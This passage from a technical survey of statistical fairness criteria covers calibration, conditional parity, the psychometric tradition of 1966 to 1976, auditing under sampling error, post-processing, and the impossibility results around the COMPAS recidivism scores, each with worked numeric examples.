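P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) × P(R = r | S = s, A = a) = s,

where the sum runs over the old scores r with ℓ(r) = s. The weights can differ from group to group, because one group may contain more people with a particular old score. This doesn't matter, since an average of numbers that all equal s is s. The new score is therefore calibrated by group.

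If the repayment rates in both groups are 90% for grade A, 60% for grade B and 60% for grade C, the new scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Grades B and C now share a score, which loses no information about repayment because applicants with either grade were equally likely to repay.

The American credit scores that Barocas and colleagues examined run from 0 to 100 and are not probabilities. In data on 174,047 people, the share who avoided serious payment problems at each score was roughly the same for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers. Replacing each score with the overall share of borrowers at that score who avoided such problems would therefore make the scores roughly calibrated by group.

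Calibration across the whole population is a weaker property. The lender who scores all 2,000 applicants 0.45 achieves it, but that score violates sufficiency.

### Comparing people who share a chosen feature

Auditors sometimes compare decisions among people who have the same education, experience or income. If W is the chosen feature, the statement is R ⊥ A | W. The version for decisions, Ŷ ⊥ A | W, is called conditional statistical parity. Mitchell and colleagues note that it becomes separation if W is the outcome Y. If W instead includes every feature except A, any fixed rule that ignores A satisfies the statement, because it gives the same decision to people whose other features match.

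Whoever chooses W decides which differences between applicants can excuse a difference in treatment. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that doesn't require a degree, and 60 of the men and 20 of the women have one. The employer hires half of the graduates in each group and nobody else, so it hires 30 men and 10 women.

| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
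| Others | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| All applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The employer passes the test when W is education, though it hires men at three times the rate of women. If it introduced the degree requirement to keep women out, the test fails to detect the discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warn against conditioning on the mechanism a decision maker uses to discriminate. The table alone doesn't show whether education is such a mechanism or a legitimate qualification.

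Conditional statistical parity is not strictly a relaxation of independence, because independence doesn't guarantee it, although Barocas and colleagues call it one in their dictionary of metrics. If the employer hired the same 30 men, all 20 female graduates and 10 other women, it would accept 30% of each sex overall, but among graduates it would accept 50% of the men and 100% of the women.

A very detailed W can also leave some people with no one to compare them to. When the auditor matches Makhlouf and colleagues' twelve applicants on education and experience, four have no counterpart of the other sex, so their treatment doesn't affect the result. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that an employer could choose W to suit itself, and they recommend leaving the choice to legal or subject experts.

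### Educational and employment testing, 1966 to 1976

The psychometricians' work on fair tests grew out of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money. Critics asked whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if it makes consistent errors in predicting the later performance of the group's members. She compared the admission test scores and college grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

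Cleary's criterion is close to sufficiency, but she predicted grades with a straight regression line. Barocas and colleagues write that her criterion follows from sufficiency. Hutchinson and Mitchell disagree, and a small example supports them. Suppose that students in two equally large groups take a test, and those who score 0, 1 and 2 later earn 0, 1 and 4 points, whichever group they belong to, so sufficiency holds. Half of the first group scored 0 and half scored 2, while everyone in the second group scored 1. The best straight line for all the students predicts −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 points. These predictions are half a point too low for everyone in the first group and half a point too high for everyone in the second, so the test fails Cleary's criterion, but only because the true relationship is curved.

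In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He proposed setting cutoffs so that each group's acceptance rate is proportional to its success rate. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the groups' acceptance rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

Darlington's four criteria, from the same year, specify how strongly group membership may correlate with the score. The table below applies them to a case where the correlation with the outcome is 0.5 for test scores and 0.2 for group membership. The last column gives the equivalent criterion when the variables are jointly normal.

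| Required correlation between group and score | In this example | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Group–outcome correlation ÷ score–outcome correlation | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Group–outcome correlation | 0.2 | None (Thorndike's rule) |
| Group–outcome correlation × score–outcome correlation | 0.1 | Separation |
| Zero | 0 | Independence |

Darlington preferred instead that an institution decide openly how much it values selecting members of a minority, and count that value as a difference in predicted performance.

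In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. She called this the equal opportunity model, and computer scientists gave the same formula almost the same name in 2016. In *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, Cole worked out what each selection rule would mean for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one of her cases, a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed.

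| Selection rule | Minority applicants accepted | Majority applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Acceptance proportional to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 20% | 20% |

Institutions commonly used the rule in the first row, which Cleary's definition of bias supports. In another of Cole's cases, an institution that selects the applicants most likely to succeed accepts no minority applicants, although 16% of them would succeed. Cole's own rule accepts 17% of them, and the expected success rate among everyone selected falls from 81% to 75%.

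Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values in 1973 without recommending them. Three years later, Petersen and Novick set out two full pairs of conditions for decisions. Equal true positive and true negative rates are separation, and equal positive and negative predictive values are sufficiency. They endorsed neither pair and thought institutions should maximize expected utility, counting the social value of reducing disadvantage.

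Research on definitions of test fairness then largely stopped. By the mid-1970s several of the researchers had concluded that each formula contains a value judgement that statistics can't settle. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Nancy Cole's later conclusion: "There were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness."

### Metrics that do not fit

Thorndike's rule has no counterpart among the three criteria. It compares the number of people accepted with the number who would succeed, and neither set of people contains the other. In the loan example, the lender accepts 560 people from group a, where 600 would repay, and 380 from group b, where 300 would. The ratios are 93% and 127%, and a ratio above 100% cannot be the share of any group.

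Thorndike's criterion and sufficiency are incomparable, as Barocas and colleagues write in the notes to a chapter of their book, although the dictionary in that chapter lists Darlington's version of the rule as a relaxation of sufficiency. Suppose that in each group, 80% of accepted applicants repay and 20% of rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, so that sufficiency holds for the decision. If the lender accepts half of group a and a quarter of group b, then 50% of group a and 35% of group b would repay if everyone received a loan. Thorndike's ratio is therefore 100% for group a and 71% for group b.

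Treatment equality requires the same ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. The lender in the loan example makes 80 false positives and 120 false negatives in group a, a ratio of 0.67, and 140 and 60 in group b, a ratio of 2.33. The requirement can be written as Ŷ ⊥ A among the people whom the lender misjudged, but this matches none of the three statements because it conditions on a set defined by both Y and Ŷ. Separation holds in this example and the ratios still differ, because group b contains more actual negatives. Some philosophers nevertheless treat unequal ratios as a sign that a decision maker cares less about one group.

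Equal overall accuracy, which compares the share of correct decisions in each group, also doesn't match any of the three statements. Makhlouf and colleagues state that equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy, but this can fail when base rates differ. For example, a lender with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups decides correctly for 84% of a group with a 60% base rate and 87% of a group with a 30% base rate.

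Other criteria need information that the joint distribution of A, R and Y doesn't contain. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a decision maker to treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to define how similar two applicants are for the purpose at hand. In 1966, Robert Guion suggested a special case for employment, that people equally likely to succeed at a job should have equal chances of getting it. An employer can later see who succeeded, but never how likely each person was to succeed, so this probability has to come from a model.

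Under a counterfactual criterion, a decision is fair if the applicant would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Two lenders could have identical records of groups, scores and outcomes even though only one of them would have decided differently if its applicants' groups had been different.

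## Testing a criterion on data

An auditor has only a sample of records from the joint distribution of A, R and Y. The auditor estimates the rates that a criterion requires to be equal from these records, works out how much of any gap could be due to chance, and decides how large a gap to tolerate.

### Rates and curves by group

For a yes-or-no decision, the auditor only has to calculate one or two rates per group. A score has many possible cutoffs, so the auditor has to compare whole curves.

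The auditor tests independence by plotting the share of each group that scores at or below each value and checking whether the curves coincide. Comparing acceptance rates at one cutoff is not enough, because they can match even when scores depend on group. Suppose half of group a scores 0.6 and half 0.4, while half of group b scores 0.9 and half 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.5, the lender accepts half of each group. At 0.7, it accepts nobody from group a and still accepts half of group b. The decisions at 0.5 satisfy independence, but the scores do not, because each applicant's score reveals their group.

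The usual graph for separation is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the probability that a random person with Y = 1 scores higher than a random person with Y = 0. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Two groups can have the same ROC curve even though the score violates separation. If a lender subtracts 0.1 from every score in group b, the ranking within the group and its curve stay the same, but a single cutoff will generally accept fewer of the group's repayers. Separation also requires each cutoff to fall at the same point on both curves.

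To test sufficiency, the auditor plots the share of people with Y = 1 at each score, with a separate curve for each group. Sufficiency requires these calibration curves to coincide, and if the score is calibrated by group, they lie on the diagonal. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model, without any fairness constraint, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. The curves for White, Black and Asian people, and for men and women, were close to the diagonal. The researchers expect this whenever a well-trained model can detect group membership. A model may therefore pass a sufficiency test even if its developer did nothing beyond ordinary training.

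### How many checks are enough

One cutoff is too few, so an auditor might test ten or add other comparisons. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can rule out every difference between two groups. A criterion here assigns each person a number based on their features and requires the average to be the same in both groups. For equal acceptance rates, the number is 1 for people the model accepts and 0 for everyone else. If two groups satisfy every criterion on a finite list but their features are distributed differently, they violate some criterion that is not on the list.

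Smola and Smola use advanced mathematics, but a score with three possible values is enough to show the idea.

| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Group b | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Difference in points | −25 | +50 | −25 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.5, so they pass a test of equal averages. They fail the test if we replace each score with its value in the last row, which is −25 for scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and +50 for a score of 0.5. The average is then 12.5 in group a and −25 in group b. This method distinguishes any two groups with different score distributions, because the gap between the two averages is proportional to the sum of the squared differences in the last row, which is zero only if the distributions are identical.

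For a score with three possible values, two well-chosen checks would be enough, since the shares of people with each value add up to 100%. Each additional value requires another check, so no finite number is enough for a score with infinitely many values. The same reasoning applies to error rates, which are compared among people with the same outcome. In practice, the remaining difference may be tiny. When Smola and Smola applied the best possible criteria to data on COMPAS defendants, the difference left after two criteria was too small to measure.

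They conclude from the theorem that satisfying a checklist cannot certify fairness, and write, "Unfairness thus originates in the data, not in the algorithm." But the theorem only shows that the groups' data differ. By their definition, data on men and women violate a criterion if the two groups differ in average height, even if a lender's model ignores height. A lender that accepts every applicant treats both groups alike, however much their features differ. And if a lender relies on an irrelevant feature on which the groups differ, that is the lender's choice, so it is odd to blame the data alone. The theorem is more useful when applied to the scores themselves, where it shows that equal rates at finitely many cutoffs do not prove that a score with infinitely many values satisfies independence or separation.

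### Sampling error

The lender in the loan example accepts 56% of group a and 38% of group b. If its 1,000 applicants from each group are a random sample of a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 14 to 22 percentage points. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in 95% of samples.) With only 50 applicants from each group and the same rates, the interval would run from −1 to 37 points, so the true gap could be zero.

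Separation is harder to test because each rate is calculated from only part of a group. In a sample of 50 applicants from each group, 30 in group a and 15 in group b would repay. If the lender accepts 24 and 12 of them, the true positive rates are both 80%, but the confidence interval for the gap runs from −25 to 25 points, so the auditor can't rule out a large gap in either direction.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated when a small group's rejection rate is high enough to be statistically significant. If 30% of all applicants are rejected, a group of ten needs at least six rejections. If half are rejected, it needs nine. If 90% are rejected, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members, because everyone in a smaller group could too easily be rejected by chance.

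A non-significant result in a small group is weak evidence of equal treatment. In simulations with a built-in gap of 15 points, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports detecting the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. It recommends treating undetected gaps as unresolved. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found that for 12 of the 15 patient characteristics it tested, there was too little data to reliably detect a gap even as large as the one observed. The largest gaps were between groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as race and insurance, but the audit's plan did not include significance tests for these gaps.

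### Tolerances

In a very large sample even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so an auditor also needs a tolerance. This can be a maximum difference between two rates or a minimum ratio, and the two can give opposite results. Acceptance rates of 2% and 1% differ by 1 point, but their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points and have a ratio of 0.83. An auditor who allows a difference of up to 5 points passes the first pair and fails the second. One who requires a ratio of at least 0.8, as in the American four-fifths rule, fails the first and passes the second.

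A third option is to limit the mutual information between score and group, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For two equally large groups, it ranges from 0 bits, when score and group are independent, to 1 bit, when the score reveals the group completely. The lender's decisions in the loan example contain 0.024 bits of information about group membership. In the example with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, the decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 contain 0 bits, but the scores contain 1 bit. Mutual information between score and group thus takes account of every cutoff. But few people can judge how serious 0.024 bits is, and because the measure can't be negative, random variation tends to make independent variables look slightly dependent.

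Whatever the measure, the auditor should compare the tolerance with the whole confidence interval. The system passes if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval contains a limit of the tolerance, the result is inconclusive. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own product, used a tolerance of 5 points either way for differences in error rates. No measured difference exceeded 1 point. For race, the interval lay within the tolerance, but the company warned that its data gave it limited power to detect a 5-point gap. The interval is still some evidence that any gap is tolerable, as long as it is reliable for so small a group.

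Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, show that a pass or fail can mean little when the measured gap is close to the tolerance. They used a language model to classify people's employment status and ran it at two levels of numerical precision. The gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.057 at the higher precision and 0.042 at the lower, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the same model failed and then passed. At the lower precision it also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. Wherever a change in computing set-up altered a verdict at the original cutoffs, the confidence interval contained the tolerance, so a careful auditor would have called the result unresolved under both set-ups.

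### More than two groups or outcomes

With several groups, an auditor can report the largest gap between any two of them. Grazioso and colleagues extend this to decisions with several possible results by taking the largest gap across all pairs of groups and all results. They compared this measure with the common shortcut of merging all results but one. On a version of the Adult data with three classes based on income and education, the largest gap between men and women was 32 percentage points. When they used the shortcut, merging all classes except the one with low income and low education, the gap was 5 points. Across their experiments, the shortcut usually understated disparities, by up to 40 points.

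For independence, an auditor can avoid the problem by comparing each class with the rest, since one of these comparisons will contain the largest gap. For separation, this isn't enough. Suppose a college's model misclassifies 20% of future graduates in each of two groups, but the errors in one group are all labeled as dropouts and those in the other as students who will still be enrolled. Comparing graduates with everyone else shows no difference between the groups. Comparing dropouts with everyone else dilutes the difference, because it mixes future graduates with students who will still be enrolled.

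The largest gap between any two groups also tends to grow with the number of groups, even if nobody is treated differently. If two groups of 50 people both have a true acceptance rate of 50%, the measured gap will be about 8 points on average. With ten such groups, the largest gap will average about 22 points. A tolerance that suits two groups would produce frequent false alarms with ten.

### When the score is continuous

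Testing separation is comparatively simple when the outcome is yes or no. The auditor divides people into those with Y = 1 and those with Y = 0, and tests independence within each set. One method is to shuffle the group labels among the repayers many times and count how often a shuffle produces a gap at least as large as the real one. This controls the rate of false alarms for any sample size.

Testing sufficiency requires comparing people with the same score, but if the score is continuous, hardly any two people share one. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can overcome this obstacle without further assumptions. If a test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of samples under every distribution where conditional independence holds, it also detects any violation in at most 5% of samples. It is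 therefore no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, explain the result with a variable that matters only through its thirtieth decimal place. In a lending version of the example, this digit of the score is odd for everyone in group a, 90% of whom repay, and even for everyone in group b, 30% of whom repay. Sufficiency holds because the exact score determines a person's group, so knowing the group adds no information about repayment. But an auditor would see two groups with practically identical scores and very different repayment rates, which is also what they would see if the digit were random and sufficiency failed badly. A test that avoids a false alarm in the first case must therefore miss the violation in the second.

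An auditor testing a continuous credit score for sufficiency can reasonably assume that people with similar scores are similarly likely to repay, but the result then depends on that assumption. This assumption is unnecessary if the score has only a few values, like the ten COMPAS levels, or if the auditor tests sufficiency for decisions. Testing separation requires a similar assumption if the outcome is continuous, such as a patient's medical costs.

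Many auditors sort scores into bins, which can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a score is calibrated by group, and a bin contains people with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. If 80% of group a's members in the bin score 0.6 and 80% of group b's score 0.8, then 64% of group a's members in the bin repay and 76% of group b's do. The score satisfies sufficiency, but the bin shows a 12-point gap in repayment rates. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer people, which increases the sampling error.

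Shah and Peters propose an alternative test, which can check sufficiency by predicting both repayment and group membership from the score and seeing whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is reliable if both predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss violations that cancel out, for example if group a repays more often at low scores and less often at high ones. He et al. trace the false alarms of a popular family of tests to errors in such predictions. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) presents a test that is less affected by these errors and tries it on fairness tasks.

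### Four lending rules for American credit scores

The credit study by Barocas and colleagues applies these methods to real scores. The Federal Reserve published the data, which describe 174,047 people in 2003: 133,165 White, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. The scores came from the credit agency TransUnion. A person counts as having defaulted if, during the study period, they were at least 90 days late on any account, had a new account sent to a collection agency, or acquired a public record such as a bankruptcy.

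The distribution of scores differed strongly by race. The ROC curves had similar shapes, but the area under the curve was noticeably larger for White people than for Black people, so the score was better at distinguishing repayers from defaulters among White people. Barocas and colleagues then compared four ways to set cutoffs, assuming that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns.

| Rule | Cutoffs | Effect on the groups |
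|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Most profitable for each group | Asian repayers are twice as likely as Black repayers to get a loan |
| Single cutoff | The same for everyone | Acceptance and error rates can differ, because the scores do |
| Independence | Separate, for equal acceptance rates | All four groups have the same chance of a loan, but Black defaulters are over three times as likely to get one as Asian defaulters |
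| Separation | Separate, for equal error rates | Repayers have the same chance of a loan in all four groups, and so do defaulters |

The first two rules probably differ little. A given score meant roughly the same chance of repayment in each group, so the groups' most profitable cutoffs should be close together. To satisfy independence, the lender has to lower the cutoff for groups with low scores, which means lending to more people who default, and raise it for groups with high scores, which means turning away more people who would repay. Maximum profit earned the most, followed by the single cutoff, separation and then independence.

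Barocas and colleagues don't give profit figures, because they assumed the cost ratio and had only summary statistics. They could move the cutoffs but couldn't train a new score with a criterion in mind. Such a score might have satisfied the criterion at a lower cost. The existing score is proprietary, so nobody outside the company knows exactly which outcome it was built to predict. The recorded outcome covers all of a person's accounts, not the loan a lender would be deciding on.

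Sampling error matters little for the overall rates, even in the Asian group. But the scores run from 0 to 100, so there are on average only about 80 Asian people at each score. If 90% of them avoid default, the estimate of that rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so small gaps between the calibration curves may be due to sampling error.

### Adjusting decisions to meet a criterion

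Developers can enforce a criterion by changing the data before training, adding a constraint during training, or adjusting the decisions afterwards. Adjusting the decisions requires only each person's score and group. A separate cutoff for each group is usually enough to satisfy independence, but separation may also require the lender to make some decisions at random.

Suppose the best the lender can do in group b is to accept 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. In group a, where its score is more accurate, one cutoff accepts 77.5% of repayers and only 10% of defaulters. If the lender accepts a random ninth of group a regardless of score and applies this cutoff to the rest, its rates in group a also become 80% and 20%. Separation now holds, because the lender deliberately makes worse decisions about group a. A common objection is that such adjustments treat people with the same score differently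 because of their group.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies how much usefulness predictions lose in general when they must satisfy separation. It measures violations by the information that predictions give about group membership once the outcome is known, and usefulness by the information they give about the outcome. If randomization is allowed, each further reduction in violations, up to exact separation, reduces usefulness by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. Mixing at most two predictors can come as close as desired to the best possible trade-off. The loss is measured in bits, so a lender would still have to work out what it means in money or in loans.

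The loss from requiring separation can fall entirely on one group. Smola and Smola measured how well decisions distinguish the two outcomes by subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate. On ten random splits of each of three datasets, the best rule that satisfied separation did as well in the harder-to-predict group as any cutoff could, and all of the loss fell on the easier-to-predict group.

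When a single cutoff on calibrated scores violates sufficiency, a lender can also use randomization to restore it. For example, a lender might have calibrated scores for 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Group b | 20 | 20 | 60 |

If the lender accepts everyone who scores 0.5 or more, 79% of the accepted applicants in group a repay, compared with 70% in group b. Among those it rejects, 10% in each group would have repaid. The lender can remove the gap by also accepting a random ten of the 30 applicants in group a who scored 0.1. Of the 80 people it then accepts from group a, 56 (70%) repay, and the figure for rejected applicants remains 10%. The decisions now satisfy sufficiency, although nine of the ten extra loans will probably default.

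In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) show how to find the best such rule for any score with finitely many values. For each group, they determine which pairs of repayment rates (one for accepted applicants and one for rejected applicants) a lender could achieve. They then choose the lowest-cost pair that is achievable in every group. The same method can find the rule that comes closest to separation while satisfying sufficiency exactly, and this rule often performs almost as well as the lowest-cost rule.

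## Checking which criteria can hold together

A lender's or court's predictions can pass one fairness test and fail another on the same data. This is usually unavoidable when groups have different base rates and the predictions are imperfect. Researchers proved the best-known results about this conflict in response to the dispute over COMPAS risk scores for defendants.

### The COMPAS figures

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica tested COMPAS. ProPublica took defendants from Broward County, Florida, combined medium and high scores into one "higher-risk" label, and checked whether police arrested each defendant again within two years. Y = 1 means rearrest, so a false positive is a defendant with a higher-risk label and no new arrest. The data cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

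| | Black defendants | White defendants | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% | |
| Higher-risk label, among those not rearrested | 44.8% | 23.5% | Separation |
| Low-risk label, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% | Separation |
| Rearrested, among those with a higher-risk label | 63.0% | 59.1% | Sufficiency |
| Not rearrested, among those with a low-risk label | 65.0% | 71.2% | Sufficiency |

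ProPublica tested separation, which fails by about 20 percentage points for each kind of error, while the developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), tested sufficiency. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica chose statistics that don't account for the groups' different base rates.

The label came much closer to passing Northpointe's own test, but didn't pass exactly. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, the gap in rearrest rates was 4 points (95% confidence interval about 0 to 8). Among those labeled low-risk, it was 6 points (about 3 to 9), so chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap.

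The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp then tested the ten-level score itself. They used regression to see whether race changed the relation between score and rearrest in ProPublica's data. They concluded that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and White defendants. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.7 in both groups.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The surplus hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. Removing the extra reoffenders need not change the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label. Predictive values do change, because they depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. If the correction removed the same share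 of reoffenders from each race, the rearrest rates among defendants with a higher-risk label would fall from 63% and 59% to about 54% and 50%.

### Independence with sufficiency

Suppose the base rates differ, so that A and Y are not independent. No score can then satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Barocas and colleagues derive this from the contraction rule for conditional independence:

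if A ⊥ R and A ⊥ Y | R, then A ⊥ (R, Y).

The conclusion means that knowing someone's group reveals nothing about their score and outcome taken together. To see why the rule holds, write the probability of a score r and an outcome y in group a as a product:

P(R = r, Y = y | A = a) = P(R = r | A = a) × P(Y = y | R = r, A = a).

Independence makes the first factor the same in every group, and sufficiency does the same for the second, so their product is also the same in every group. Summing the products over all scores r gives the base rate P(Y = y | A = a), which must then be the same in every group too. This contradicts the assumption that base rates differ.

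The contrapositive, with ⊥̸ for "not independent", is

if A ⊥̸ Y, then A ⊥̸ R or A ⊥̸ Y | R.

The book has a misprint here, with A instead of R after the last bar.

This result assumes only that base rates differ between groups. It holds for outcomes with any number of values, and even for a perfect score. If a lender could foresee every repayment and scored people 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would not, 60% of group a and 30% of group b in the loan example would score 1, which violates independence.

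If a score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates, its distribution can't be the same in both. Among people in either group who score r, a share r repay, so each group's average score equals its base rate. In the loan example, the averages must be 0.6 and 0.3, so the distributions differ. Smola and Smola extend this argument to scores that meet the criteria only approximately. If each group's average score is within 0.05 of its base rate, the two averages must still differ by at least 0.2.

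### Independence with separation

Here Barocas and colleagues also need to assume that the outcome has only two values and that the score carries some information about it. They credit the proof to Shira Mitchell and Jackie Shadlen.

Take a decision that satisfies separation, and let t be its true positive rate and f its false positive rate in every group. A group with base rate p contains a share p of repayers, whom the lender accepts at rate t, and a share 1 − p of defaulters, whom it accepts at rate f. The group's acceptance rate is

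p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (t − f).

If another group has base rate q, the two acceptance rates differ by

(p − q) × (t − f).

Independence requires this difference to be zero. Since p and q differ, t must equal f, so the lender accepts defaulters as readily as repayers and its decisions carry no information about repayment. In the loan example, the difference is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the gap between acceptance rates of 56% and 38%. The proof for scores is the same, with t and f replaced by the probabilities that a repayer and a defaulter receive a given score.

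Relaxing both criteria lets a lender accept repayers at a higher rate than defaulters, but the possible difference grows only in proportion to the relaxation. Smola and Smola prove that in either group this difference, t − f, can't exceed the sum of the gap in acceptance rates and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the gap in base rates. If a lender allows a 5-point gap in each and the base rates are 30 points apart, the difference is at most 33 points. The lender in the example can have a difference of 60 points because it has an 18-point gap in acceptance rates between the groups.

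*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses how this relation depends on base rates. According to the paper, many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity, another name for independence, because checking it doesn't require reliable data on outcomes. An institution that follows such a framework may also want equal error rates, and the equation above shows what it would have to give up to satisfy both.

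### Separation with sufficiency

The positive predictive value of a decision depends on its error rates and the group's base rate:

PPV = (t × p) / (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of the group who repay and get a loan. The denominator is the share who get a loan. Dividing the accepted repayers by the accepted defaulters gives the same relation in odds:

odds of repayment among the accepted = (t / f) × p / (1 − p).

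Under separation, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f are the same in every group, so t / f is too. Each group's odds of repayment among accepted applicants equal its overall odds of repayment multiplied by t / f. Groups with different base rates therefore have different odds among accepted applicants, unless t or f is zero. In the loan example, t / f is 4, and the two groups' predictive values are 85.7% and 63.2%.

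Sufficiency also requires equal negative predictive values. For rejected applicants the relation is

odds of default among the rejected = ((1 − f) / (1 − t)) × (1 − p) / p,

and these odds differ between the groups unless t or f is 1. To satisfy both conditions, a lender must have t = 1 and f = 0, or t = 0 and f = 1. It must be always right or always wrong. Giving everyone the same decision doesn't help. If the lender accepts everyone, for example, the positive predictive value is the base rate, which differs between the groups.

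Barocas and colleagues prove the conflict for any decision with some false positives, but they overlook the exception of a lender that is always wrong. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) note this exception in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* and call such a predictor "maximally error-prone". The exception matters little in practice, because reversing all the lender's decisions would make them all correct.

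The formula also shows how large the conflict is. Suppose the lender wants accepted applicants from group b to repay as often as those from group a, without turning away more repayers. It would have to accept only 40 defaulters from group b instead of 140. Group b's positive predictive value would then be 240/280, or 85.7%, but group b's false positive rate would be 5.7%, compared with 20% in group a.

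Suppose that, in both groups, COMPAS had labeled 63% of the people who were later rearrested as higher risk, and 61% of the people with that label were rearrested. These percentages are close to the actual figures for all defendants. Given the recorded base rates, the false positive rates would have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. Most of the gap ProPublica reported is therefore expected from an imperfect label with equal predictive values. The calculation doesn't explain why the rearrest rates differed, or whether the police were equally likely to catch reoffenders of each race.

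### What Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved

Writers often merge two different results from the time of the COMPAS dispute. The encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that people speak of the "Kleinberg-Chouldechova impossibility theorem". But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan studied scores, while Chouldechova studied yes-or-no decisions, and they used different conditions.

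Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions, which *Fairness Metrics* (2020) lists as calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. The two balance conditions restrict only the average scores among people with the same outcome, so they are weaker than separation.

A short proof, which follows Smola and Smola's, needs only these averages. Let m be the average score of repayers and n the average score of defaulters, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

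p = n + p × (m − n) and q = n + q × (m − n).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p − q = (p − q) × (m − n). Since p and q differ, m − n must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the repayers' average score can exceed the defaulters' by 1 only if every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0, which means the score predicts repayment perfectly.

Chouldechova showed that a decision generally can't have equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal positive predictive values. She didn't require equal negative predictive values, so her result has an additional exception. A lender that accepts half the repayers in each group and no defaulters meets all three conditions, because everyone it accepts repays. But in the loan example, 57% of the applicants it rejects from group a would have defaulted, compared with 82% from group b, so the decision violates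 sufficiency.

Two papers from 2026 extend these results. Smola and Smola replace calibration with sufficiency and prove that a score can satisfy both sufficiency and separation only if it fully reveals the outcome. They also show how the conflict weakens as base rates converge. Suppose a score is calibrated and its average among people with the same outcome differs by at most 5 points between the groups. If base rates are 30 points apart, the score can miss the actual outcome (0 or 1) by at most 17 points on average. In the COMPAS data they use, base rates are 13 points apart and the limit rises to 38 points. For comparison, giving everyone a score of 0.5 would miss by 50 points.

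Grazioso and colleagues prove that separation and sufficiency also conflict when the outcome has more than two values. Their main condition is that at least one decision must be possible for people whatever their outcome. Suppose a college can place any student on a watch list, whether the student will graduate, drop out or still be enrolled. Separation requires that students with the same outcome be equally likely to be on the list in every group, and sufficiency requires that the mix of outcomes on the list be the same in every group. Both can hold only if the groups have equal rates of graduation, dropping out and continued enrolment.

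### Where the results stop

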